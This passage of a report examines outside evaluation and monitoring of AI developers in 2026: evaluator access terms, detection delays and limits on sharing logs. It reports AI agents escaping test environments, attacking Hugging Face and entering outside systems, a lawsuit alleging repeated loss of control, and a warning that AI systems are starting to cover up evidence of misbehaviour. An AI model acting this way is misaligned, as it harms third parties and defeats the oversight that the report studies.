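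METR's arrangement is more independent. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). It can also describe the nature of any redaction and say whether it agrees. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares the top tier to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but unlike a bank, which can't ask its inspectors to leave, Anthropic admitted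 METR voluntarily.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They will receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The details come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length:

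| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a wider test of the monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
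| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Two of the four claims Apollo will examine show how an audit can cover monitoring: that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Apollo has good reason to test both, because a clean internal record does little to support the first claim if the second is false.

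Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

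thezvi welcomes the assessments but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Illinois will require exactly that check, so the state's audits could fill part of the gap from 2028.

### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three cases from 2026 have dates that allow at least a rough estimate of how long the problem took to come to light.

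| Incident | Date of the actions | Date it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | 5 days from the start to disclosure, 9 to OpenAI's finding |
| An OpenAI agent reached files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | 44 to 74 days |
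| Claude models entered three outside organisations' systems during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | About three months or more for the earliest tests |

(Anthropic may have learned of its cases some time before it disclosed them, so the last row isn't strictly a detection time.)

In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack four days before the developer knew that its agents were responsible. The attack had lasted only about two and a half days. A monitor that takes three weeks to detect a problem is of little use against such a short attack, though that delay would be respectable for detecting a small shift in test scores.

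Developers probably miss some incidents, which never enter the record. Incidents that take longer to discover also enter it later, so an average taken too early understates the delay. Suppose half of all incidents surface after a week and the other half after 200 days. Someone checking 60 days after a group of incidents occurred would know only about the first half and would calculate an average delay of 7 days, when the true average is about 104.

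There are more cases than these three. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these were self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Dates for all of them would allow a much better estimate of detection times. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it has worked extensively to address such behaviour and that every major AI company faces the same challenge (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

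All of these incidents concern unauthorised actions, so they show how well developers watch their agents but are only indirect evidence about the monitoring of capability claims. Probes to a public endpoint would not have detected the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running in an internal test and one of the two models was unreleased. A successful break-in is still relevant to capability claims because it proves an ability. If a developer had claimed that its model could not break into a real company, the claim would have been false by 13 July at the latest, and an auditor who relied on the developer would have heard about it a week later.

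Problems could become harder to detect. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should protect the tools that record the systems' activity as critical security infrastructure.

### What holds outside monitoring back

Logs of real use are the best evidence of rare behaviour, but they are full of personal information. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that companies often can't legally share such logs without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent it. Even without names, the times and details in an incident report could help somebody identify a user. One solution is to share only summaries, as Anthropic does with Clio, a tool that describes broad patterns of use. The researchers who built Clio acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. A summary of ten million conversations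 can show that people use a model mostly for programming, but it could easily omit ten harmful conversations.

Companies also worry that evaluators will take their secrets to competitors, and attackers target the organisations that hold those secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. For the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, the two outside researchers worked under escort on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

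Apollo has somewhat better terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not suppress a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Employees also have to be willing to talk. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). If he is right, a longer list of approved contacts may not help much.

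The main cost is skilled labour, since a year of simple probes can cost less than a cup of coffee. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). At least one evaluator has access to money, as METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But participants in NIST's workshops reported difficulty hiring qualified people, and money alone may not solve that quickly.

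Providers' terms of access limit even low-cost monitoring. A provider can restrict automated requests, close an account or stop returning the data a monitor needs, and an outside operator usually has no right to object. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can run a copy, but people can also modify the weights and run them privately, where outsiders have no endpoint to probe.
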